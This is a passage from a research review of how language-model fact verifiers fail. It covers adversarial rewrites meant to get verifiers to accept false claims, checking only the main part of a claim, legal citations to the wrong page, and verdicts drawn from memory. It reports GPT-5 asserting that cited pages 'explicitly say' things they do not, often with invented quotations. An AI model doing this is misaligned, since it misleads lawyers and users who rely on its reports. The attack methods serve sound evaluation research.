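### When an altered claim is no longer a valid test

An altered claim may be true, ambiguous or about something else. Reversing the roles in "Halden merged with Norvik" leaves the meaning unchanged because merging is symmetric. The claim that Norvik closed its Oslo office is debatable because a reader could, with some strain, take "it" in the Halden article to mean Norvik. Labelling such claims false inflates a verifier's measured false acceptance rate, as wrong labels do in existing benchmarks. Automatically shuffling the words of a true claim can cause the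 opposite error, because the shuffle may reverse the roles and make the claim false while the test still labels it true.

Thorne's answer for the contest was to discount attacks that produce many invalid claims:

potency = share of valid claims × average of (1 − FEVER score) over all systems

A claim is valid if it is grammatical, has the right label and meets the task's guidelines. Discounting for invalid claims changes the ranking of the attacks. One automatic method, which searches for rewording rules that fool a particular classifier, had a failure rate of 55%, but only 18% of its claims were valid, so its potency was 10%. The handwritten negation rules had a lower failure rate, 42%, but 96% of their claims were valid, so their potency was 40%. Unmodified FEVER claims scored 34% by the same formula, so even the negation rules, the best attack, added only about 6 points to what the systems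 already got wrong.

This correction is still rough because it multiplies the whole failure rate by the share of valid claims without checking whether the failures occurred on those claims. The method with 18% valid claims would score above zero even if the systems failed only on its invalid claims.

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, check each claim individually. They took 400 refuted FEVER claims and had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrite each one in five styles, for 4,000 rewrites in all. The evidence stayed the same. A rewrite was supposed to keep the false statement while getting the verifier to stop rejecting it. The check has three steps:

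1. A language model splits the original claim into tuples of subject, relation, object and modifiers. "Norvik Wind bought Halden Energy in 2019" becomes (Norvik Wind, bought, Halden Energy, in 2019).
2. A preservation gate turns each tuple back into a sentence and asks an inference model whether the rewrite entails it. Separate rules check that dates, quantities and words such as "only" have survived. The rewrite passes if it preserves every tuple, even if it adds other details.
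3. The valid success rate counts only rewrites that pass the gate and also change the verdict. The raw success rate counts every changed verdict.

The two verifiers were Gemma-7B and BERT, both fine-tuned on FEVER. Cen and colleagues tested each verifier only on claims it had correctly refuted before the rewrite, which left 375 for Gemma and 331 for BERT. The data splits they list contain only supported and refuted claims, so a changed verdict should mean that the verifier labeled the rewritten claim as supported.

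| Style of rewrite | Rewriter | Gemma, raw | Gemma, valid | BERT, raw | BERT, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | GPT-4.1 | 17.1% | 2.4% | 12.7% | 10.3% |
| | Mistral | 40.5% | 4.8% | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| Complex sentence | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.7% |
| | Mistral | 68.3% | 8.8% | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| Mixed facts | GPT-4.1 | 16.5% | 8.3% | 31.1% | 13.3% |
| | Mistral | 37.1% | 4.3% | 58.6% | 14.2% |
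| Omitted details | GPT-4.1 | 41.1% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| | Mistral | 78.4% | 0.3% | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Added unsupported detail | GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| | Mistral | 41.9% | 6.7% | 39.0% | 12.7% |

Most of Mistral's apparent successes disappear. For example, one original claim was that *Danger UXB*, a British television series, is a desk. Mistral's conversational version called it a television show, and the verifier correctly accepted this. Filtering rewrites by their embedding similarity to the original doesn't solve the problem. For GPT-4.1's omissions, such a filter lowered the success rate against Gemma only from 41.1% to 40.3%, while the gate lowered it to 2.1%.

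Cen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 invalid rewrites that had changed the verifier's verdict. All 40 then passed the gate, but only 9 still changed the verdict.

A low valid success rate doesn't show that a verifier is robust. Its denominator includes invalid rewrites, so the rate is also low when the rewriter rarely produces a valid claim. The false acceptance rate on valid rewrites would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it. The table does show that BERT has a serious weakness. When GPT-4.1 put the false claims BERT had caught into more complex sentences, BERT accepted at least half of them.

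Shared content may contribute to such failures. Among GPT-4.1's valid rewrites with mixed facts that succeeded, 38 of 44 against BERT and 30 of 31 against Gemma added details that the evidence supports. This fits the idea that matching details make a false claim more acceptable, but it's only suggestive without the same count for valid rewrites that the verifiers rejected.

In a human audit of 400 rewrites, about one in five of those that passed the gate had not preserved the original claim. The gate's inference model was trained partly on MNLI, so it may itself be biased towards word overlap, and none of the extra rules checks who did what to whom. A rewrite that reversed the roles could therefore pass as faithful. Anyone who adapts this method to build relational tests should have people check the reversals.

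### How realistic constructed errors are

Kryściński and colleagues chose their rules after studying the summarisers of the time, whose most common errors were wrong names, numbers and pronouns. InFi-Check's operations follow the FRANK categories, which also come from real summaries. The test claims therefore contain realistic kinds of error but at unrealistic frequencies, since Kochelka's large models stated a wrong relation in only about 1% of outputs.

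Constructed errors also seem easier to detect than real ones. When the task was only to detect whether a summary contained an error, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 90% on InFi-Check and 77% on FRANK. The corresponding figures were 89% and 78% for DeepSeek V3.2, and 87% and 76% for o3. Some of this gap may come from disagreement among FRANK's annotators.

Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their constructed examples, using labels that indicated only whether each summary contained an error. Its balanced accuracy on their own test rose from 51% to 83%, but on FRANK it stayed at 72%. On six other fact-checking benchmarks, its average F1 score fell from about 74 to 70. What the model learned about the constructed errors was evidently of little use elsewhere. When the training examples also included the evidence, the kind of error and a correction, accuracy on FRANK reached 81% and the average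 F1 score rose to 84. Training on constructed errors can therefore teach a verifier something general, but a good score on more errors of the same kind doesn't show that the verifier will do well on other errors.

Accuracy also depends on which model writes the errors. When DeepSeek V3.2 applied the same nine operations, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy at naming the errors fell from 65% to 44%, and that of the two trained InFi-Checkers fell from 91–92% to 81–82%.

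A better test would collect relational errors that current models actually make and have people confirm them. If 1% of sentences contained such an error, people would have to check about 20,000 sentences to find 200. Using a verifier to preselect sentences would reduce this work, but it would leave out the errors that the verifier misses.

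## How large language models judge partial and topical matches

Many of the altered claims described so far have a single error, in the main statement. A language model can catch such an error by comparing the claim with the source's sentence about the same event. Two experiments from 2026 test cases where that comparison isn't enough. In one, the main statement is true and the error is in a lesser part of the claim. In the other, a lawyer or judge cites a page that is on the right topic but doesn't make the point it is cited for.

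### Checking the whole claim or only its main part

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, treat a claim as a list of constraints, the separate things that must hold for the claim to be true. They compare two procedures for checking the list:

- Full checking accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every constraint.
- Salient-constraint checking accepts a claim if the evidence supports the most prominent constraint, and ignores the rest. This is usually the main subject and predicate, which a reader can check against a single passage.

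The Halden article shows where the procedures differ. It reports that Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind from Brandt Capital and that Brandt closed its Oslo office after the sale.

| Claim | Main part | Other part | Full checking | Salient-constraint checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden bought Norvik from Brandt, which later closed its Oslo office | Supported | Supported | Accept | Accept |
| Norvik bought Halden from Brandt, which later closed its Oslo office | Contradicted | Supported | Reject | Reject |
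| Halden bought Norvik from Brandt, which had already closed its Oslo office | Supported | Contradicted | Reject | Accept |

Only the last claim separates a model that checks everything from one that checks only the main part. Standard benchmarks contain few claims like it, because their makers usually produce false claims by altering something prominent, such as a number, a trend or a label. Both models get the same score on those claims.

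### Claims with a true main part

Liu and colleagues started from true claims in three existing datasets. NLI4CT has reports of breast cancer trials, SciTab has tables from computer science papers, and SciVer has charts from similar papers. For each claim, GPT-5-mini wrote a graph of true statements in three layers:

1. Five observations, each a fact that the evidence states directly.
2. Three context statements, each combining at least two observations.
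3. Three interpretations, each combining at least two context statements.

GPT-5-mini then altered one context statement or interpretation, left the observations unchanged, and wrote a false claim based on the alteration. One author checked the claims and kept 583 of 685. Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous.

In one example, a trial admits only Japanese women with HER2-positive invasive breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. The false claim gives the same disease and tumour size but says that women of any ethnic or geographic background can enrol. A model that checks only the medical criteria will accept it.

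The printed examples raise some doubt about what the claims test. GPT-5-mini had instructions to write claims that no single sentence could refute, yet the sentence restricting the trial to Japanese women refutes this one by itself. The example therefore tests whether a model checks every part of a claim, but hardly tests whether it can combine facts. In the SciTab example, the altered statement is that systems using a technique called TVmax are the most accurate in all three settings of an experiment. The table shows TVmax with the best overall score in the two settings where it was tried, but has no TVmax result for the third. A model that accepts the statement has overlooked a missing result, an error many human readers would excuse.

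### How much accuracy falls

The table shows the share of the new false claims that each model accepted. The number in parentheses is the rise, in percentage points, over the model's false acceptance rate on the datasets' own false claims, which equals its drop in accuracy. The last column gives the false alarm rate on true claims.

| Model | Trials | Tables | Charts | False alarms: trials / tables / charts |
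|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.3% (5.4) | 9.0% (2.0) | 12.3% (4.8) | 20% / 25% / 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.3% (6.4) | 17.5% (9.5) | 26.6% (11.2) | 16% / 21% / 22% |
| o4-mini | 23.2% (14.2) | 23.0% (11.0) | 36.6% (24.4) | 14% / 16% / 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.6% (11.7) | 33.0% (14.0) | 49.3% (8.4) | 29% / 42% / 33% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 26.1% (12.7) | 26.0% (15.0) | 39.4% (26.7) | 14% / 13% / 24% |
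| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% (9.3) | 16.5% (8.0) | 23.9% (14.5) | 16% / 34% / 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% (5.4) | 10.5% (3.0) | 16.9% (11.7) | 24% / 25% / 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.3% (6.4) | 12.5% (3.0) | 14.1% (5.1) | 24% / 35% / 47% |

GPT-5.4 loses 2.0 to 5.4 points of accuracy, and Gemini 3.0 Flash loses 12.7 to 26.7. The smallest drops may be noise. With 200 claims and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200)). Each drop is a difference between two such sets, so its margin is about 6 points, which is larger than any of GPT-5.4's three drops. Still, accuracy fell in all 24 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because the eight models judged the same claims, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

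Length doesn't explain the result either, although the new claims tend to be longer. When Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 of the standard false claims from each dataset in a longer, more formal style, accuracy on them barely changed. They also had Gemini 3.0 Flash reword 50 of the new claims per dataset to test whether GPT-5-mini had an advantage on claims it had written, and found no consistent effect.

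Larger models do better, but they still reject fewer of the new false claims than of the standard ones. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters rejected 93.6% of the standard false claims about trials and 73.4% of the new ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that salient-constraint checking is the models' default procedure. That seems too strong. A model that always used this shortcut would accept all of the new claims, and GPT-5.4 accepted 9% to 12% of them. Suppose that a model uses the shortcut on some share of claims and performs as well as usual on the rest. Then:

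share = (false acceptance on new claims − false acceptance on standard claims) / (1 − false acceptance on standard claims)

The resulting figures for the eight models range from about 2% for GPT-5.4 on tables to 31% for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts. These may be too high, because even a model that checked every part of a claim would make more mistakes when the error was subtler.

The paper's other evidence for the shortcut comes from the models' written reasoning on the trial claims. A language model scored each piece of reasoning from 0 to 100 for how completely it checked the claim. Gemini 3.0 Flash's reasoning averaged 91 when it correctly rejected a new false claim and 65 when it accepted one. This fits the idea that models accept such claims after checking too little. But part of the difference comes from the scoring rules, which favor rejection. One of the four criteria gives the lowest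 marks to reasoning that notes a gap but accepts the claim anyway, and another gives full marks for rejecting a claim that goes beyond the evidence. The scores also agreed only moderately with a human annotator's (a rank correlation of about 0.47).

### Missing facts or missing inferences

A model might accept a false claim because it overlooked the relevant facts in a long document, or because it had the facts and failed to draw the conclusion. To find out which, Liu and colleagues tested the eight models again with different amounts of help:

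| What the model received besides the original evidence | Effect on accuracy on the new false claims |
|---|---|
| The five observations | No consistent gain: flat on trials, slightly up on tables, down on charts |
| Observations and context statements | Moderate gains |
| The full graph, with interpretations | Near-perfect on trials and tables, back to the starting level on charts |

Listing the relevant facts didn't help much, so the main problem probably isn't that the models fail to find them. Liu and colleagues infer that the models can't combine the facts on their own.

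The first row is good evidence against a retrieval problem. The last row is weaker evidence about inference, because the full graph contains the true version of the statement that GPT-5-mini had altered. A model given the full graph only has to detect that two sentences conflict. In the trial example, even the observations include the sentence "Only Japanese women are eligible". If a model given that sentence still accepts the claim, it has failed to compare the two, which requires very little inference.

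### Stricter instructions move the threshold

If models check too little by default, telling them to check everything might fix this. Liu and colleagues tried five prompts on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Under the most permissive prompts, the model was told not to reject a claim merely because evidence was missing. Under the strictest, it was told to split the claim into parts and accept it only if the evidence explicitly supported every part. The ordinary prompt was between these in strictness.

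Gemini's results with the five prompts lay along a single ROC curve, which plots the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted. Stricter prompts made Gemini reject more of the false claims, but also more of the true ones. A prompt that improved its judgement would have moved it to a better curve, where it accepted fewer false claims without rejecting more true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the ordinary prompt lay on the same curve as Gemini, near the strict end.

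Signal detection theory separates these two effects. The formulas below follow *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), with accepting a claim as the response:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(share of true claims accepted) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is higher when the model separates true claims from false ones better. The criterion, c, is higher when the model is stricter. For the trial claims, the error rates in the table above give these values:

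| Model | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Claude accepted about half as many of the false trial claims as Gemini (13.8% against 26.1%), mainly because it was stricter. It was hardly better at telling true claims from false ones. GPT-4o-mini, however, was clearly worse at this than the other models at any level of strictness.

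Small differences in d′ mean little. The theory assumes that making a model stricter leaves its sensitivity unchanged, but *Represented but misread* (2026) found this only roughly true in small open-weight models. Manipulating response bias mainly moved the criterion, but it also changed d′ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

Training had much the same effect as prompting. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the new kind of claim, the model became more likely to reject claims in general, and its reasoning didn't improve.

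*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports a related experiment in which judges checked whether cited documents were still in force. The judges relied on a record of which documents had been replaced when they were given one, and if it had gaps, they caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did from the texts alone. When a label warned that the record was unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges largely went back to relying on the texts, and their false alarms returned.

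### The right case on the wrong page

American courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. A database search catches most of those citations, but not citations to real cases that fail to support the lawyer's point. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether language models catch this second kind of error.

The model receives a paragraph of legal writing with one citation marked. If the citation gives a page number, the model also receives the text of that page, and otherwise the whole cited document. It must answer yes or no to whether the citation supports the paragraph's point and explain why. The citations come from court opinions and from briefs, the arguments that lawyers file with a court. Verma made false examples in three ways:

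- *Wrong case*: the citation now refers to a case from an unrelated document.
- *Same document*: the citation now refers to another case cited earlier in the same opinion, which is likely to concern similar law. The briefs lack the earlier paragraphs needed for this.
- *Wrong page*: the case stays the same and only the page number changes.

The model therefore has the text it needs, and any mistake it makes is in judging that text. The table gives results on court opinions for 8 of the 14 configurations. The last two columns show results for a stricter prompt.

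| Model | Wrong case caught | Same document caught | Wrong page caught | False alarms | Wrong page, stricter prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 66.3% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
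| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 83.2% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |

Models accept a substitute more often the closer it is to the original source. Across all 14 configurations, they caught 95% to 100% of the wrong cases, 74% to 93% of the cases from the same document, and 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 59.8% of the wrong pages and accepted the other 40% or so, with a false alarm rate of 13.1%.

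Models did better on briefs, where they caught 52% to 83% of the wrong pages. Verma suggests that briefs may state narrower points than opinions do, which would make a wrong page easier to recognise, but didn't test this. The figures for briefs are less certain because only 145 citations from briefs give a page number.

### Invented quotations

In one example, a court opinion cites a case about the bonds of a Trump casino for the proposition that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364, which is correct, to 371, which describes a prospectus's warnings about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation. It quoted a sentence about considering an alleged misrepresentation in its context and said that the case "explicitly says" this, but the sentence is not on page 371.

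About two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted came with an explanation of this kind, asserting that the page expressly states something it doesn't. Most of the wrong-page examples contain a quotation, which gives the model an easy test: look for the quoted words. In 92% of the examples with a quotation that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, those words were nowhere on the page. (In the other 8% they were, so accepting the citation may have been correct.)

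Verma attributes the errors to topical matching, in which a model treats a page about the same dispute or doctrine as support without checking that it states the point. Models detected wrong pages less often than wrong cases, which fits this explanation well. One of the few wrong cases that a model accepted also fits. The paragraph being checked quotes a Supreme Court decision on whether courts can review the drawing of congressional districts, and the substitute was a Supreme Court decision on the Voting Rights Act. Both decisions concern electoral districts, but only the original contains the quotation.

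Topical matching may not be the whole explanation. The invented quotations could come from the paragraph, which already states the point in question, or from parametric memory. GPT-5 attributed a sentence to the wrong page of *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, a well-known Supreme Court case on age discrimination, and that sentence closely follows the Court's actual holding. A model that remembers what the case decided can accept the citation without using the page. Verma's detailed error analysis covers only GPT-5, so it is unclear how often other models invent text.

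### How reliable the labels are

An altered citation may still be correct if the neighbouring page continues the same argument. To check for this, three legal analysts labelled samples of 23 citations per dataset without seeing the intended answers. On average they agreed with 88% of the intended labels for opinions and 84% for briefs, so the measured detection rates may be somewhat too low.

If 12% of the altered citations are in fact good, a rough correction using the earlier formula for label errors lowers the false acceptance rate of GPT-5.4 with reasoning from 40% to about 34%. But the 12% is a guess, because the analysts' disagreements include citations that Verma hadn't altered, and the samples are tiny. The analysts also saw the full cited document, while the models saw only the page. An analyst who found the point elsewhere in the case may have approved a citation that the page alone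 didn't support, which would make the wrong-page labels look less accurate than they are.

### A stricter prompt for citations

Verma then added instructions aimed at these failures. The model had to look for any quoted words on the page, decide whether the page supported the specific point, and avoid saying that the page "expressly states" something unless the words or a close paraphrase were there. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case.

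With the prompt, all 14 configurations caught more wrong pages, by 10 to 28 points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. Searching for quotations doesn't explain the whole gain, since GPT-5 improved on opinions by 14.1 points on examples with a quotation and by 10.5 points on those without. False alarms also rose, by 1 to 25 points across the two datasets. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical overall rather than more selective.

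This is nearly right for most models. On opinions, d′ for wrong pages rose in 12 of the 14 configurations, but only by 0.1 to 0.3, such as from 1.4 to 1.5 for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 1.4 to 1.1 because false alarms tripled. These values are approximate, since the false alarm rates seem to include valid citations without page numbers.

Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception because it became more selective. On opinions, it caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages, while false alarms rose by 1 point. On briefs, the share of wrong pages it caught rose from 54.0% to 77.3%, while false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.1%. Opus had been the most lenient model, and some of its leniency evidently came from not checking the page closely. It still accepted nearly half of the wrong pages on opinions.

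### What the experiments say about shared entities

Neither experiment measures entity overlap, though both come close. In *When Verification Fails*, the instructions for writing false claims forbade new entities and values, so most of those claims probably have full entity overlap, as the third Halden claim does. But many of the standard false claims must have it too, since a reversed trend or a swapped label needs no new name. The comparison varies the location and subtlety of the error, while entity overlap stays high in both groups. It shows that a model may leave part of a claim unchecked. An entity match could be one reason for stopping early, but so could any other sign that the main part is true.

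Verma's wrong pages test topical similarity within one case. The parties stay the same throughout a case, so changing the page keeps the people and companies roughly constant. However, lawyers often cite cases for general rules that contain no names. "Statements must be analyzed in context" has no entities, so its entity overlap with the casino page is undefined. A verifier that only counted names could not have accepted the citation because of shared names. The error resembles entity matching because the model mistakes a sign of relevance for support.

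The two tests also require different judgements. In the trial example, the source contradicts the claim, and a model that compares the right sentence with the claim will detect the conflict. A wrong page usually just omits the point without contradicting it, so the model has to detect that something is missing. That may be why GPT-5.4 accepted only about a tenth of the false scientific claims but 40% to 52% of the wrong pages on opinions. Differences in the length and subject of the texts could also explain some of the gap.

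Some developers already include instructions about shared names in their prompts. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tells the model to ignore a passage about a different thing with the same name, such as a planet when the claim concerns a chemical element. This guards against mistaken identity, but it doesn't cover a passage that reports a different deal between the companies in the claim. To catch that, a verifier has to check whether the passage describes the same deal.

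Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, provide evidence that bears more closely on relational errors. They tested agents that have to find the cited opinions themselves, using a free legal database and web search. Some of the errors in the test cite a real case but misstate its holding (what the court decided). More than half of these misstatements are genuine mistakes that language models made when asked for a case's main holding.

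| Kind of error | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The wrong-page figures partly reflect access to data, because for many cases only commercial databases have the page numbers. A fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The figures for misstated holdings are more informative. GPT-5 missed 17% of them and Opus 4.8 missed 34%, although both were good at recognising cases that don't exist. GPT-5 also flagged passages much more readily. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a real error, compared with 76% for Claude Code, so part of the gap between the two miss rates may again reflect a difference in strictness.

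### A model from late 2026

There appear to be no published results for either main experiment on models released in late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), by Do Rosario and Atef of the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai. They gave GPT-6 Astra 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact and told it to reject a claim if any important part was missing from the evidence, contradicted or overstated. These instructions are close to the full checking that *When Verification Fails* recommends.

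GPT-6 Astra still accepted 14.1% of the 198 unsupported claims. It also rejected about 27% of the supported ones. For comparison, Do Rosario and Atef ran Jev, a much cheaper commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability:

| Verifier | False acceptance | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.1% | 27% | 1.7 | $8.93 |
| Jev | 23.2% | 18% | 1.6 | $0.05 |

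The false alarm rates and d′ values follow from the published counts and percentages. Astra accepted far fewer unsupported claims, but mostly because it was stricter, just as Claude was stricter than Gemini.

The 14.1% false acceptance rate probably isn't the best GPT-6 Astra can do. At the low-effort setting used here, it did no internal reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. At high effort it reasoned only briefly (a median of 21 tokens), and its false acceptance rate fell only to 13.1%. Do Rosario and Atef didn't try a prompt that encouraged longer reasoning. Some of the accepted claims may also be mislabeled, because Seo and colleagues found many wrong or debatable "unsupported" labels in similar data. The benchmark mixes many kinds of error, so the 14.1% rate doesn't show how many of the accepted claims had the right names in the wrong relation.

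## Verifiers that answer from memory instead of the source

A verifier can accept an unsupported claim because its names match those in the source, or because familiar names lead the model to recall something from training. In the second case, the verdict reflects parametric memory rather than the source. GPT-5 may have approved a citation to the wrong page of a well-known Supreme Court case because it recalled what the Court decided. Suppose the source is "Google advertises on YouTube" and the claim is "Google owns YouTube". The claim is true, but the source doesn't support it. A verifier might accept it for either reason, and the verdict would look the same.

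### Unrelated premises and replaced names

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They used Levy/Holt, an inference dataset in which the premise and the hypothesis always name the same two entities. They first asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the premise with a random one about the same two entities. For the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", they changed the premise from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" to "George Bush resided in Texas". A random premise rarely entails the hypothesis, so a model that accepts the entailment is nearly always wrong.

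GPT-3.5 accepted 41.3% of the hypotheses it believed to be true and 18.8% of the others. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B were also about twice as likely to accept a hypothesis they believed. The names match equally well in both groups, so matching can't explain the difference. (The true false acceptance rates are probably a little lower, because 9.6% of the random premises turned out to entail the hypothesis by accident.)

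This is still only a correlation. The hypotheses that a model believes may also be vaguer, and so easier to infer from almost anything. A second experiment deals with this by replacing the names in both sentences and leaving the predicates alone. "India exports tons of rice", which entails "India exports rice", became a statement about a place called Sloterdijk and its exports of oatmeal cookies. The correct verdict stays the same. Half of the pairs are entailments, so GPT-3.5's two error rates follow from the published precision and recall:

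| Names in both sentences | False acceptance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 8% |
| Type labels, such as "location X" | 41% | 24% |
| Random rare names | 35% | 34% |
| Random common names | 25% | 45% |

When the original names were replaced, GPT-3.5 accepted far fewer hypotheses, whether or not the premise entailed them. A verifier that only compared names would have given the same verdicts as before. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names as "indices" to their memory. Common names may cause the most false alarms because the new statements, such as one that Helsinki exports apples, conflict with what the model learned in training.

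Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. Its acceptance rates with random premises fell from 41.3% to 39.0% and from 18.8% to 17.6%, so it became slightly stricter without relying less on memory.

The effect resembles the claim-only bias of models trained on FEVER. But as *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out, this bias comes from pre-training, so cleaning up a labelled dataset won't remove it.

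### Results on newer models

*Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-premise test. The score is a model's acceptance rate for hypotheses it already labels true minus its rate for the rest, in percentage points. It was 19 for Llama-3-70B, 23 for Llama-3-8B, 26 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 33 for Mistral-7B. GPT-3.5's difference in the earlier paper was about 22 points, though the two papers calculate it slightly differently.

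Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores by 3 to 11 points. Fine-tuning on sentence pairs with random names lowered them further, to between 6 and 13. In one such pair, "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" entails "Steve Jobs died in London". Both sentences are false, so a model that answers from memory gets the pair wrong.

Memory can also make a model ignore good evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, asked seven models for verdicts without evidence, several times per claim. When a model had given the same wrong verdict every time, accurate evidence corrected it in only 25% to 44% of cases. Llama-3-8B corrected 31% of these errors, but 95% when the claim concerned an event after its training data ended. It could evidently use evidence when it had no firm belief to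 overcome. (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, so this isn't a general rule.)

Sun and colleagues also gave the models false evidence and counted it as a success when a model kept its correct belief. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the truth, but keeping the belief would be a failure if the aim were to check whether the evidence supports a claim.

Models can often reach a verdict with no source at all. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found that Llama 3.1 did so for about half of the claims they gave it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested whether verdicts survive when the evidence disappears. A model labels a FEVER claim and cites sentences from a document. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, four times over.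 The right answer should become "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. The table shows the share of claims that still got their original label, "supported" or "refuted":

| Verifier | Before deletion | After one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
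| Llama-3.1-8B, also trained on documents without the evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the persistent verdicts to parametric memory, but their test can't distinguish memory from name matching. The remaining sentences come from the same document and mostly concern the same people and places, so a verifier that matched names would also keep its verdict. Some of those sentences may even support the claim, because FEVER's annotators didn't mark every piece of evidence. The result for ordinary fine-tuning is also less surprising because the study left out claims labelled "not enough information", so that model had never seen an example of the answer it was supposed to give.

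### Judges that overrule the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) test memory more cleanly in *Judging Against the Reference*. Developers often give a language model a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and have it judge whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. Lee and colleagues swapped the reference for a different entity of the same type. For example, they changed the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, so the judge should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". Comparing the names would give the right verdict in both cases, so matching names can't cause the errors.

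The table shows results for six of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, with randomly chosen swaps. The last two columns are error rates with the swapped reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | False acceptance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96% | 36% | 58% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93% | 35% | 77% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 50% | 15% | 86% |
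| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 57% | 19% | 68% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99% | 85% | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 95% | 8% | 1% |

Four of these judges lost more than 40 points. GPT-4o's errors were mostly wrong rejections, and it rejected 86% of the answers that matched the swapped reference. Qwen-2.5-72B more often made the opposite mistake, accepting 77% of the answers that were true but contradicted the reference. Relying on memory over the reference can therefore cause both kinds of error, and a test that contains only false claims would miss one of them.

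Random swaps are an extreme case, because a judge might reasonably treat Bing Russell's listing as Mowgli's enemy as a clerical error. When Lee and colleagues used plausible wrong answers instead, GPT-4o's loss on SciQ fell from 49 points to 22. When they chose swaps that agreed with a judge's own mistaken beliefs, the loss almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently follow a reference that didn't contradict those beliefs.

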